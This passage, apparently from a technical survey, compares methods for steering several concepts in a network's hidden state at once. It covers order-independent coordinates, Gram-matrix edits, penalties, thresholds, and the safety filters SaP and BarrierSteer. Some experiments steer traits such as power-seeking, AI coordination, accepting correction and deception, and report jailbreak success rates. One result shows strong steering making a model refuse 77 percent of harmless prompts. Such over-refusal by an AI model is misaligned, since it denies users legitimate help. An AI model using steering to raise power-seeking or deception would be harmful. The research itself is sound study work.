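Their steering vectors are differences of means. Ordinary steering adds αℓw, where w is the unit direction, ℓ is the length of the difference and α is the strength, so a state that already shows the trait strongly moves as far as one that doesn't. When they set a trait instead, they move the state to a target position along w. A strength of +1 is the average position of examples with the trait, and −1 is the average position of examples without it. This is the single-concept edit with a target taken from the data, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

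They also rescaled the strengths, because a model responds to each vector only over a limited range. For power-seeking, the response rose between strengths of about −0.6 and 0.5 and then flattened or fell, so they stretched this interval to run from −1 to +1.

Setting two overlapping traits in turn is sequential correction, so the result depends on the order. The new coordinates remove this dependence. With the steering directions as the rows of W, they are

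z = G⁻¹Wh

These k numbers are the coefficients in z₁w₁ + … + z_k w_k, the part of h that lies in the span of the steering directions. To steer, the method replaces one or more of the coefficients, rebuilds this sum and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. In the example, h is −2.03w_A + 1.72w_B. Replacing one coefficient does not alter the other, so replacing both gives the same state in either order. Ogasawara and colleagues give essentially this proof for any number of linearly independent traits.

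Coordinate i is also the inner product of h with the dual direction v_i. The method therefore reads along the dual directions and writes along the original ones, while the joint edit does the reverse. If a user sets all k coordinates to z, the result is the same as a joint projection with Gz as its target inner products, so the methods differ only in whether a target is a coordinate or an inner product. If the user sets only some traits, this method also keeps the remaining coordinates fixed, while the joint edit keeps the remaining inner products fixed.

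### Why the vectors still overlap

In Ogasawara and colleagues' method, *orthogonal parameterized steering*, the unit vectors that represent the steering vectors in the new coordinates are perpendicular, but the steering vectors themselves do not become perpendicular in the model's hidden state. Raising A's coordinate by 2 adds 2w_A to the hidden state. B's coordinate stays the same, but B's plain reading, w_B·h, rises by 1.2, the same amount as after A's ordinary edit. Keeping that reading fixed requires moving along A's dual direction instead.

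Using coordinates makes no difference if the edit only adds a fixed amount to each one. Adding 2 to A's coordinate and −1 to B's gives h + 2w_A − w_B, which is the sum of the two single-concept edits. Coordinates can help only if the edit sets them to target values or uses different step sizes.

### Power-seeking, coordination and other traits

Ogasawara and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B Chat with multiple-choice questions about five traits: seeking power, seeking wealth, coordinating with other AI systems, accepting correction and short-sightedness. A trait's score is the average difference between the logit of the answer that shows the trait and the logit of the other answer.

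They measure *sensitivity* as the standard deviation of one trait's score as the strength of a second trait varies from −2 to 2, averaged over strengths of the first. A low value means the second trait interferes little. Five pairs of traits had cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, and measuring both traits in each pair gives ten results.

| Method | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.51 |
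| Setting in turn, measured trait first | 0.98 |
| Setting in turn, measured trait last | 0.36 |
| Setting in the new coordinates | 0.83 |

The new coordinates do better than setting the measured trait first and worse than setting it last. When two traits are set in turn, one has to come first and the other last, so the average over both is about 0.67, lower than the 0.83 for the new coordinates. The new coordinates make the outcome independent of order, but they do not reduce the total interference on this measure.

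Much of the improvement over plain addition seems to come from setting trait values rather than from the new coordinates. Wealth-seeking and short-sightedness have a cosine of only 0.03, so the coordinates hardly matter for them. Yet wealth-seeking's sensitivity fell from 0.57 with addition to 0.22 with the new coordinates, and setting the traits one after the other gave 0.21 or 0.23. The step sizes may also contribute, because before rescaling, going from −1 to +1 moves the state by one full steering vector when setting a trait and by two when adding.

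Low sensitivity is useful only if the trait itself still responds, so Ogasawara and colleagues also measured how far each trait's score could move between strengths −1 and +1 while the second trait stayed at one end of its range. They repeated this on Qwen3 8B, and again with GPT-5-mini rating open-ended answers from 0 to 10. These repetitions covered six results instead of ten.

| Test | Second trait | Addition | Setting in turn | New coordinates |
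|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, logit gap | −1 | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Llama 2, logit gap | +1 | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Open-ended answers, rating | −1 | 1.95 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
| Open-ended answers, rating | +1 | 2.79 | 0.16 | 3.29 |
| Qwen3 8B, logit gap | −1 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B, logit gap | +1 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The strongest evidence for the coordinates comes from the open-ended answers, where setting the traits one after another had almost no effect. It is unclear why, given how far the same method moved the logits. On Qwen3, plain addition had the widest range when the second trait was at +1.

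The simpler method did better in a test on truthfulness, toxicity and bias. On Llama 3.1 8B, setting the concepts without the new coordinates scored 84.0 percent on truthfulness, 96.0 percent on toxicity and 72.0 percent on bias, compared with 78.5, 95.0 and 69.5 percent with them. The unsteered model scored 63.0, 89.0 and 59.5 percent.

### Warmth without sycophancy

Ogasawara and colleagues motivate their method with the case of a psychotherapy chatbot, which should be warm towards patients without simply agreeing with them. To find a warmth direction, they had language models write answers to 1,000 prompts at five levels of warmth, keeping the facts, advice and degree of agreement the same. They then tried to lower sycophancy and raise warmth at the same time.

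| Steering | Sycophantic choices | Warm choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy only | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth only | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, "orthogonal" addition | 51.5% | 42.0% |
| Both, set in the new coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

The new coordinates recovered 13 points of warmth compared with plain addition, at the same level of sycophancy. The model still chose warm answers less often than it did without steering.

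The additive variant scored only one point lower than setting the coordinates. The change of coordinates cannot explain this, because with the same vectors and step sizes the variant should have matched plain addition exactly. Ogasawara and colleagues give no separate formula for the variant. In their appendix, they describe orthogonalisation as removing one vector's projection onto the other, which would be a Gram-Schmidt step and would change the vector. Different step sizes could also explain the result.

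The remaining loss of warmth may come more from the data than from the algebra. Ogasawara and colleagues plotted the training examples in the plane of the two directions and found few in the region for warm but not sycophantic answers. The warmth direction may also partly represent length, because the warmest answer was longer than the coldest for 79.5 percent of the prompts.

### How much orthogonality contributes in larger methods

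Some steering methods combine orthogonality with other safeguards, and removing one part at a time shows what each contributes. *GEMS* (Deng, 2026) steers a model along three directions, for empathy, accountability and minimalism, whose pairwise cosines range from 0.74 to 0.87. For every new token, at each of twelve layers, it uses Gram-Schmidt to make the directions perpendicular to the attention component's current output and then to each other. It then mixes them into that output, keeping the output's length unchanged.

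Deng tested whether Qwen3.5-4B could still solve the first 50 problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Deng also measured how well the model predicted ordinary text, using perplexity (lower is better).

| Version | Problems solved | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46 of 50 | 14.82 |
| Full method | 49 of 50 | 15.15 |
| Without orthogonalisation | 46 of 50 | 15.49 |
| Plain addition | 2 of 50 | 25,173 |

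Plain addition destroyed the model's abilities. Keeping the length constant and editing only the attention output prevented this. Orthogonalisation was not needed for this, since the version without it still solved 46 problems. When Deng applied the full method to the output of the whole layer instead, the model solved only 2 problems.

These tests measure damage, not whether all three traits appear in the text. To check the balance between the directions, Deng measured how far the later hidden states had moved along three perpendicular axes in 20 text samples. Just after the edited layers, the shifts were 0.72, 0.41 and 0.30 with orthogonalisation and 1.31, 0.29 and 0.27 without it, so orthogonalisation spread the signal more evenly. However, Deng built these axes with Gram-Schmidt too, so the third represents only the part of minimalism that the other two directions do not share.

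Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, learn new directions instead of transforming existing ones. Their method, MAT-Steer, trains a steering vector θ_i for each attribute together with a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token's hidden state a:

a + the sum of gate_i(a) θ_i over all attributes

The method then rescales the result to the length of a. Training moves the hidden states of undesirable answers towards those of desirable ones, while penalties keep most gates near zero. Another penalty, the sum of the squared cosines between the steering vectors, makes them nearly orthogonal.

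On Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 49.9 to 61.9 percent on truthfulness, from 48.1 to 57.6 on toxicity and from 51.8 to 60.3 on bias. Orthogonality accounted for little of these gains. Training with the main objective alone gave 53.8 percent on the test half of the truthfulness questions. Adding the orthogonality penalty raised accuracy to 54.4, while adding the penalty for unnecessary interventions on undesirable answers raised it to 56.7.

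The penalty makes the steering vectors orthogonal to one another but not to any probe direction, so editing along one vector can still change the probe readings for other attributes.

### A perpendicular basis with an overlapping target

ORBIT, a method that Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, introduce, turns part of the hidden state instead of adding vectors to it. It computes an orthonormal basis for the space that all the requested traits span, and uses this basis to separate the part of the hidden state to turn from the part to leave alone. The new direction for the first part is

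the sum of g_i w_i over all traits, with g_i = max(0, −w_i·h)

The gate g_i is zero if the state already points towards trait i, and grows as the state points further away from it. To suppress a trait, the method reverses the sign of w_i. The method turns part of the state without changing that part's length.

The basis is perpendicular, but the w_i in this sum are the original overlapping directions, so interference remains. In the example, A should rise and B should fall. The gates are 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the new direction is proportional to w_A − 0.5w_B = (0.7, −0.4). Turning h to this direction gives (1.48, −0.84). The reading for A is then 1.48, which overshoots its target of 1, and the reading for B is 0.21, which is still positive when it should be negative. This calculation omits the second axis that the full method adds for each trait. ORBIT has no numerical targets, so it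 does not try to solve Wδ = r.

It can still steer text better than a sum of vectors. Ghasemi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate from 0 to 10 how strongly three models' answers expressed the requested traits. They used two benchmarks, one with 1,077 prompts and five personality traits, including deception and empathy, and the other with 1,184 prompts and five conversational tones.

| Model | Request | Unsteered | Summed vectors | ORBIT |
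|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Two traits | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Two traits | 1.66 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two traits | 1.69 | 2.27 | 3.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Three tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Three tones | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three tones | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 |

ORBIT had a clear advantage for traits, but not for three tones on the two larger models. Much of its gain came from an optional step that adds a vector after the turn. For pairs of traits on Qwen-2.5-7B, ORBIT scored 2.43 without this step and 3.51 with it.

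Ghasemi and colleagues also compared ORBIT with separate turns for each trait. When they steered Llama-3.2-3B towards empathy and sycophancy with one turn after the other, empathy scored 6.75 in one order and 7.31 in the other, while sycophancy stayed near its unsteered score of 1.94 in both. ORBIT reached 8.75 for empathy and 3.44 for sycophancy. For a concise and expert tone, ORBIT's average of 7.03 was close to the 6.91 from averaging separate turns. The published scores in these two comparisons are all multiples of 1/16 of a point, so each may rest on as few as 16 answers.

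Ghasemi and colleagues compared MAT-Steer and ORBIT on 500 prompts, steering Llama-3-8B to be more helpful, coherent and concise. MAT-Steer lowered helpfulness from 3.47 to 3.23 on a scale from 0 to 4, while ORBIT left it unchanged. MAT-Steer also made the answers less coherent and longer. Nguyen and colleagues had found MAT-Steer much more successful on the same dataset, where GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of a simpler steering method in 72 percent of comparisons, but they used a different model and scored five attributes.

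### Putting each vector at a different layer

An older heuristic leaves the vectors as they are and adds each at a different layer. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat with vectors for short-sightedness, wealth-seeking, sycophancy, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They used 500 questions per behaviour to compute each vector, 200 to choose the settings and about 300 for the test.

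Combining all five vectors at one layer mostly failed. Across eight combinations, which used sums or averages, with or without individual weights, and added or subtracted the result, only short-sightedness changed substantially in the intended direction. Spreading the vectors over layers 11 to 15 worked about as well as individual steering for short-sightedness and wealth-seeking. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and less stable, and small amounts of the agreeableness vector had the opposite of the intended effect. Sycophancy did not change, but its vector had hardly worked alone either.

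Applying each edit at a different layer does not remove the overlap. A vector added at layer 11 is still part of the hidden state when the next one is added at layer 12. The computation in between can change the first vector's effect, but it won't necessarily cancel the interference. Splitting edits across layers also did poorly in Pan and colleagues' climate experiments.

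## Conflicting targets, soft penalties and thresholds

Setting several readings exactly can take an impractically large edit, and sometimes no edit can do it. The person can then accept readings near the targets, or require only that each reading lie above or below some value. Both options relax the equation Wδ = r, which the joint edit solves exactly.

### Targets that contradict each other

Readings cannot be changed independently if some weighted sum of their probe directions is zero. The rock, paper and scissors directions, for example, lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another and add up to zero. Any edit's changes to the three readings must therefore also add up to zero, so no edit can raise rock by 1 and leave paper and scissors unchanged.

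In general, if c₁w₁ + … + c_k w_k = 0, the targets are compatible only if

c₁(t₁ − b₁) + … + c_k(t_k − b_k) = 0

This condition doesn't depend on the hidden state, so targets that conflict for one input conflict for every input, and a person can check for conflicts in advance. Redundant probes impose many such conditions. For the 85 attributes in the animal dataset, directions computed as differences of means span at most 49 dimensions, so the 85 targets must satisfy at least 36 conditions.

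When directions are dependent, the Gram matrix G has no inverse, but it has a *pseudoinverse*, G⁺, which inverts G on the eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues and sends the others to zero. The edit WᵀG⁺r minimizes the sum of the squared errors, ||Wδ − r||², and is the shortest edit that does so. For the request above, it raises rock by 2/3 and lowers paper and scissors by 1/3 each, so every reading misses its target by 1/3.

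If two probes share a direction and the person wants one reading to rise by 2 and the other to fall by 1, the compromise raises both by 0.5. A person who cares more about the first probe can give its squared error more weight, and counting it three times, for example, raises both readings by 1.25. The weights make no difference when an edit can meet both targets exactly.

The pseudoinverse does not help when directions are nearly parallel but still independent, because it then equals the ordinary inverse. At a cosine of 0.99, raising A by 2 while holding B fixed takes an edit of length 14.2. At 0.9999, the length is 141. At exactly 1, the targets conflict, and the compromise raises both readings by 1 with an edit of length 1. A tiny change in a fitted probe can therefore turn a short edit into a very long one. Numerical software usually treats eigenvalues below some cut-off as zero, so the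 cut-off determines whether it returns the long edit or the short one.

### Trading accuracy for a shorter edit

A penalty avoids this jump by putting a price on both errors and length. The edit minimises

λ||Wδ − r||² + ||δ||²

where a larger λ puts more weight on reaching the targets. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to δ is zero:

λWᵀ(Wδ − r) + δ = 0

This gives δ = Wᵀa with a = λ(r − Wδ), so the edit is again a weighted sum of the probe directions. Since Wδ = Ga, the coefficients satisfy (G + I/λ)a = r, and therefore

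δ = Wᵀ(G + I/λ)⁻¹r

The relaxed correction that Pan and colleagues proposed for steering vectors has the same form, with β in place of 1/λ. The matrix G + I/λ is always invertible, because G has no negative eigenvalues and adding I/λ raises each eigenvalue by 1/λ. As λ grows, the edit approaches the pseudoinverse solution.

For probes A and B, which start at −1 and 0.5 and have targets of 1 and −0.5, different penalties give these results:

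| 1/λ | Final reading of A | Final reading of B | Length of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 1 | −0.5 | 3.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | −0.47 | 3.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 2.12 |
| 1 | −0.26 | 0.38 | 1.02 |

At 0.1, both readings have the right sign, and the edit is a fifth shorter than the exact one. At 0.25, B's reading doesn't quite reach zero, so its probe still predicts "present" when it should predict "absent".

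The penalty shrinks some parts of the request more than others. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue g, the edit makes a fraction g / (g + 1/λ) of the requested change. With 1/λ = 0.25, this is 86 percent for moving A and B together but only 62 percent for moving them apart. At a cosine of 0.99, the fraction for moving them apart falls to 4 percent. A request to raise A by 2 and hold B then raises A by 0.93 and B by 0.85, with an edit of length 1.04 instead of 14.2 without the penalty. The edit is short because it barely separates the two concepts. Anyone using a penalty should therefore read the probes again after the edit, since an edit of modest length can leave most of the request unmet.

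With a penalty, a concept can also drift even when its requested change is zero, because its error is only one term in the sum. If some readings must stay exactly fixed, the person can first project the other probe directions onto the null space of the protected ones, then apply the penalty to the remaining targets.

### A gradient search for the edited state

The closed formula needs linear probes and squared errors. Laguna and colleagues use a search that works without either. Given a trained probe q, they look for a new state h′ that minimises

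λ × concept loss(q(h′), c′) + distance(h, h′)

where c′ lists the concept values the user wants. They then pass h′ through the rest of the network to get the new output. They had first written the task as an exact problem, to find the nearest state with q(h′) = c′, and replaced it with this penalised version. The search starts at the original state and follows the gradient with Adam, a standard optimiser.

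If the user corrects only some concepts, the list c′ contains the probe's predictions for the others. In the doctor's case, the penalty therefore pulls edema and fracture towards their new values and also discourages changes in the other eleven findings, though it does not fix them exactly.

For yes-or-no concepts, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the desired answer. This loss keeps falling as the reading grows, so the user doesn't have to choose a numerical target. Instead, the edit stops at a point determined by λ, the weight on the loss relative to distance. Suppose there is one concept, its linear probe has a weight vector of length ℓ, and distance is Euclidean. The search then stops when the probability of the wrong answer has fallen to 1/(λℓ). With ℓ = 5, this is 25 percent at λ = 0.8 and about 6 percent at λ = 3.2. At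 λ = 0.2, the state does not move, however wrong the prediction is.

Laguna and colleagues tried five values of λ between 0.2 and 3.2. A larger λ made corrections more effective on their synthetic data and on the animal photographs, as expected when the supplied concept values are true. But it took the states further from normal ones. When they plotted the synthetic data's states along the two directions of greatest variation, the edited states mostly stayed near the originals at λ = 0.2, but at 0.4 many lay outside the region that the originals occupied. Laguna and colleagues used 0.8 in most experiments, without tuning it.

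They also replaced the linear probe with a small neural network with one hidden layer. Edits guided by this nonlinear probe improved the final predictions more than those guided by the linear probe on both datasets. A nonlinear probe's gradient changes from state to state, so there is no fixed Gram matrix to invert and the search is necessary.

### Correcting more and more concepts

To test whether the edits help, Laguna and colleagues replaced growing numbers of predicted concepts with their true values and tracked how well the network then predicted the final output. On the synthetic data, with 30 concepts, an ordinary network's predictions improved as more concepts were corrected. When the output depended only on the concepts, a concept bottleneck model gained considerably more from the same corrections.

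Ordinary networks also benefited on the animal photographs, where correcting the most uncertain concepts first gave faster gains than correcting them in random order. The order made no difference on the synthetic data, where all concepts were about equally hard to predict. The method also worked on a large pretrained image model with 143 concepts, which were labelled without human input. A language model proposed the concepts, and a model that compares images with text assigned them to the photographs.

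The chest X-ray networks did not respond to corrections. They predict whether there is any finding, and edema is by definition a finding, so correcting "no edema" to "edema" should matter. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network may not rely strongly on the listed concepts. The concept probes were also much weaker on the X-rays, with an average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.74, compared with 0.99 on the animals. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

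### Training the network to respond to edits

Laguna and colleagues call a network *intervenable* if corrections improve its output. They define intervenability as the average prediction loss before an edit minus the average loss after it. Since this quantity is differentiable, they can train for it. In each training step, they pick half of the concepts at random, supply the true values, search for the edited states, and then adjust the later layers to predict the right output from these states. The earlier layers and the probe stay fixed.

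After this fine-tuning, corrections improved the predictions on chest X-rays, and the results surpassed those of a concept bottleneck model. The fine-tuning does not change the hidden states or the probe, so the later layers received the same kind of edited state as before. The initial failure therefore can't be due to the probe alone. The original later layers made little use of the changes, and fine-tuning trained them to use them. Because the network's response to the doctor's corrections comes from this training, it isn't evidence about how the original network reached its predictions.

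Fine-tuning also helped slightly before any corrections, raising the AUROC for detecting a finding from 0.789 to 0.808 on one X-ray collection. Training the network instead to predict the concepts alongside its output gave 0.785. On the synthetic data, the fine-tuned networks still responded well to corrections when Laguna and colleagues cut the labelled set from 10,000 examples to 50.

Not every network should be intervenable. A well-trained network should ignore concepts that have nothing to do with the output, and supplying the true concept values adds nothing if the hidden state already represents the concepts almost perfectly.

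### Following the gradient without a target

K-Steering, a method for language models, keeps the nonlinear classifier and the gradient but drops the distance term. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train a single classifier to recognise several attributes in the hidden state, such as six conversational tones. It has two hidden layers of 256 units and gives one score, or logit, per attribute. To steer, they compute

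L = average logit of the attributes to avoid − average logit of the attributes to add

and move the hidden state a step down the gradient of L. They can repeat this with smaller and smaller steps.

With a linear classifier, the gradient at every state would be the average of the wanted directions minus the average of the unwanted ones. K-Steering would then amount to adding fixed vectors, with the interference this causes. Any advantage over plain addition must come from the nonlinear classifier, whose gradient depends on the current state. Even with a nonlinear classifier, a single step mixes the gradients for several attributes without checking that each attribute moves as requested.

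Nothing in L limits the size of the edit, so Oozeer and colleagues chose it separately. For each combination of attributes, they searched for the largest step at which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, still rated the text coherent. They compared the method with averaged steering vectors on three models using the six tones, and on two of those models using ten debating styles. A second classifier, trained on other examples and applied to the final layer, measured how much the probability of the requested attributes rose. The figures below are averages over the five combinations of model and dataset.

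| Attributes requested | Averaged vectors | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Two | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Three | 0.04 | 0.08 |

K-Steering did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons behind these averages. The classifier's probabilities sum to 1, so the average over three attributes cannot exceed one third. The falling numbers therefore do not necessarily mean that K-Steering fails with more attributes.

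The evidence from the text itself is weaker. Oozeer and colleagues had a language model judge the texts for the attribute combinations where the classifier measured the largest difference between the two methods. The judge picked the same method as the classifier in 10 of 15 cases. With three attributes, it did so in only two of five cases and picked the averaged vectors in the other three.

Several small steps can replace one large one. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B towards one debating style and away from another, the result kept improving through ten small steps, the most they tried. With medium steps, it peaked after a few repetitions, and large steps soon made the text incoherent. Computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. They also note that the classifier covers a fixed set of attributes, so adding one requires retraining it.

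### Asking for at least or at most

People often care only whether a reading is above or below a threshold. For example, a doctor who is confident of a fracture may want the probe to give it a probability of at least 90 percent, which corresponds to a reading of at least 2.20.

Suppose concept A's reading must be at least 1 and B's at least 0, and they start at −1 and 0.5. The edit for A alone raises A by 2 and B by 1.2. B ends at 1.7, which is still above its threshold, so the shortest edit that meets both targets has length 2. If B had to be exactly 0, the edit would need length 2.92, and most of the extra length would cancel B's harmless rise.

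The general problem is to minimise ||δ||² subject to

w_i·δ ≥ r_i for every concept i

For an upper limit, we reverse the signs of w_i and r_i. Minimising a squared length subject to linear conditions is a *quadratic program*. A condition is *active* if it holds with equality at the solution. In the example, A's condition is active and B's is not.

The solution is again a weighted sum of probe directions, a₁w₁ + … + a_k w_k, but now no coefficient may be negative, since a condition can only push its reading towards the allowed side. The coefficient of an inactive condition is zero. If we knew which conditions were active, we could treat them as exact targets and use the joint edit for those alone.

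Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, prove this for controllers that keep a machine within safe limits, and give a test for whether a guessed active set is right. The test requires that the active directions are independent, that their coefficients are not negative, and that all the other conditions hold. Two probes, A and B, have four possible active sets (neither, A alone, B alone, or both). Thirteen probes have 8,192, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Mestres and colleagues instead reuse the previous active set as the machine moves and call a full solver only when the test fails.

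Thresholds do not always make an edit shorter. If A must read at least 1 and B at most −0.5, the coefficients of the joint edit are 4.06 for w_A and 3.44 for −w_B. Both are positive, so both conditions are active and the edit has the full length of 3.40. The two readings have to move apart, so correcting one does not help correct the other.

Thresholds are more useful for protection. A doctor who agrees with eleven predictions probably agrees with the yes-or-no answers, not the exact readings, so it is enough to keep each reading on the same side of zero. In the earlier example with pairwise cosines of 0.1, the doctor's two corrections lower each of these eleven readings by 0.09, so the edit only needs to protect those between 0 and 0.09.

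### Why clamping in turn can miss the nearest state

The simplest way to enforce several thresholds is to check them in order and, whenever a reading is on the wrong side, use a single-concept edit to move it exactly to its threshold. This is called *clamping*. If some state meets all the thresholds, repeated passes of clamping approach such a state, but not necessarily the one nearest the original.

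Suppose A must read at least 1 and B at least 1.5, again starting from −1 and 0.5. The smallest edit that meets both thresholds is A's own edit, which has length 2 and raises B to 1.7. Clamping B first adds w_B, which raises B by 1 and A by 0.6. A still needs another 1.4, so clamping adds 1.4w_A, which raises B to 2.34. Clamping stops there because both thresholds hold, but the total edit has length 2.15 because clamping cannot undo the unnecessary correction for B.

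Exact targets avoid this problem because the next sweep moves back any reading that has overshot. Alternating projections therefore converge to the nearest state for exact targets but not, in general, for thresholds.

Clifford Hildreth's method, from 1957, and Richard Dykstra's, from 1983, solve the problem by remembering each correction. Before returning to a condition, they remove the correction they last made for it and compute a new one from scratch. Dykstra's method works for any convex sets, and for linear thresholds it is the same as Hildreth's. With unit directions, the rule for the coefficient of concept i is

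a_i = max(0, r_i − the sum of (w_i·w_j) a_j over all other concepts j)

In the example, the coefficients converge after three passes:

| Pass | Coefficient of w_B | Coefficient of w_A | Final reading of B | Length of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.34 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.904 | 1.80 | 2.004 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.70 | 2 |

In the second pass, the method removes w_B. A's correction alone then raises B by 0.84, so B needs only 0.16 more. In the third pass, A's correction is large enough by itself. Without the maximum in the rule, the method would be ordinary sequential correction towards exact targets.

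Thresholds can conflict, just as exact targets can. If two probes share a direction and one must read at least 1 while the other must read at most −0.5, the quadratic program has no solution. It becomes solvable if the thresholds are replaced by a penalty on the shortfall, the amount by which each reading misses its threshold. A squared penalty always leaves some shortfall because it becomes negligible near the threshold, but a penalty proportional to the shortfall can remove it completely if the weight is large enough. For example, to raise A by at least 2, minimising ||δ||² plus λ times the shortfall gives the full change for any λ of 4 or more.

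### Boundaries learned from safe and unsafe text

Two methods for language models use thresholds to keep hidden states within a region associated with safe answers. The first is the Safety Polytope, or SaP, which Chen, As and Krause (2025) introduce in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. A small encoder turns the hidden state h into a longer list of features f(h), and the safe region consists of all states with

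φ_k·f(h) ≤ ξ_k for every k

where the directions φ_k and the limits ξ_k come from training. Together, the limits enclose a polytope, a region with flat faces. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), which builds on SaP, restates the rule: a text counts as safe if and only if its features lie inside.

Chen and colleagues train these boundaries only on labels of safe and unsafe, so the boundaries have no names, unlike the doctor's probes. A safe example should fall within every boundary, while an unsafe one should cross at least one. Some boundaries still specialised, for instance in kidnapping or bullying, but many rarely became active during training.

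If a state lies outside the region, the method searches for the nearest state inside, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates. Because the encoder is nonlinear, this is not a quadratic program in h. Chen and colleagues instead take 100 gradient steps on a loss that combines the distance, a penalty proportional to each violation, and in some cases a reward for moving further inside. The result is only approximately the nearest safe state. For one model, Qwen2-1.5B, the reward had a weight of 5,000 and the violations a weight of 10, so the search was unlikely to stop at the boundary.

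On Llama 2 7B, the edits reduced the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 12.9 to 0.3 percent, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 46 percent. When Chen and colleagues steered with an ordinary neural classifier instead, the success rate fell only to about 5 percent, even though the classifier recognised unsafe text more accurately than SaP (97 versus 91 percent). More accurate detection therefore does not necessarily lead to better edits. SaP also made some answers incoherent, mainly when Ministral-8B was under attack.

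### Merging many thresholds into one

BarrierSteer, from Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, replaces the flat boundaries with neural networks and the 100 gradient steps with a formula. Each network computes a *barrier* b_k(h), which is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. For every new token, the method takes the step from the previous token's hidden state to the new one and finds the nearest step u that satisfies

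∇b_k(h)·u + α b_k(h) ≥ 0 for every k

The gradient ∇b_k(h) serves as a probe direction, and its product with u approximates the change in the barrier. The condition limits how fast a barrier may change, so a violation doesn't have to disappear at once. If a barrier is at −1 and α is 0.1, the step must raise it by at least 0.1. If the barrier is at 1, the step may lower it by at most 0.1.

This is a quadratic program. With two barriers, it has the same four cases as the thresholds for A and B, and the case with both active uses the 2 × 2 Gram matrix of the gradients. For more barriers, Tran and colleagues offer a full solver, a shortcut that considers only the two most violated barriers, and a formula that merges all K barriers into one:

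B(h) = −(1/s) ln( e^(−s b₁(h)) + … + e^(−s b_K(h)) )

B is a smooth minimum of the barriers, and the sharpness s sets how closely it follows the lowest one. B is never higher than the lowest barrier, so if B is at least 0, every barrier is too. Because only one condition is left, the step has a simple formula like the one for the single-concept edit.

The merged condition is stricter than necessary because B can lie below the lowest barrier by as much as ln(K)/s. With 14 barriers, this maximum gap is 0.03 at s = 100 but 2.6 at s = 1. At s = 1, a state where all 14 barriers equal 2 would count as unsafe even though each barrier is satisfied. In a test on Gemma-2-9B, Tran and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy was 71.0 percent at s = 100 and 44.3 percent at s = 1, compared with 71.9 percent without steering. Mestres and colleagues also warn that merging can shrink the safe region and does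 not in general guarantee that the quadratic program has a solution.

Merging also loses the separate control over each reading. The merged barrier's gradient is a weighted average of the individual gradients, with most weight on the worst violation. Suppose the barriers are "A's reading minus 1" and "−0.5 minus B's reading", which start at −2 and −1. With s = 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A small step along 0.73w_A − 0.27w_B raises A's reading but also raises B's, which should fall, so the merged barrier improves while B's own barrier gets worse. Later steps can correct this once B's violation is the larger one, but the full quadratic program would have moved both readings the right way from the start.

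Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm and applied them to Qwen2-1.5B, which gave harmful answers to 22.8 percent of the test prompts without steering. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7 percent on average, and merging all 14 reduced it to 0.9 percent. With linear probes instead of neural networks, the rate was 2.9 percent, so most of the benefit did not require nonlinear boundaries.

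This test used a high strength, α = 1. In another experiment with the same model and strength but different training data, the model refused 77 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 28 percent without steering, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 55.7 to 37.8 percent. So the model may give fewer harmful answers partly because it refuses too much. At α = 0.01, refusals of harmless prompts rose only to 29 percent and accuracy did not change. Tran and colleagues also stress that their guarantee applies to the learned barriers. If a barrier misclassifies which states lead to harmful text, keeping its value positive does not make the text safe.

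The main reason for merging is speed. Tran and colleagues measured the time that steering added per token:

| Number of barriers | Full quadratic program | Two most violated | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 ms | 7 ms | 1.3 ms |
| 12 | 35 ms | 16 ms | 2.4 ms |
| 60 | 275 ms | 29 ms | 8.8 ms |

With 60 barriers, computing the gradients took 242 of the 275 milliseconds. Gradients of linear probes don't have to be recomputed for each state, because each is just the probe's weight vector. Hildreth's method then needs only the Gram matrix and one coefficient per probe, however many dimensions the hidden state has. For the doctor's thirteen linear probes, there is little reason to merge the thresholds and lose the exact solution.

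## Choosing the distance that a joint edit minimises

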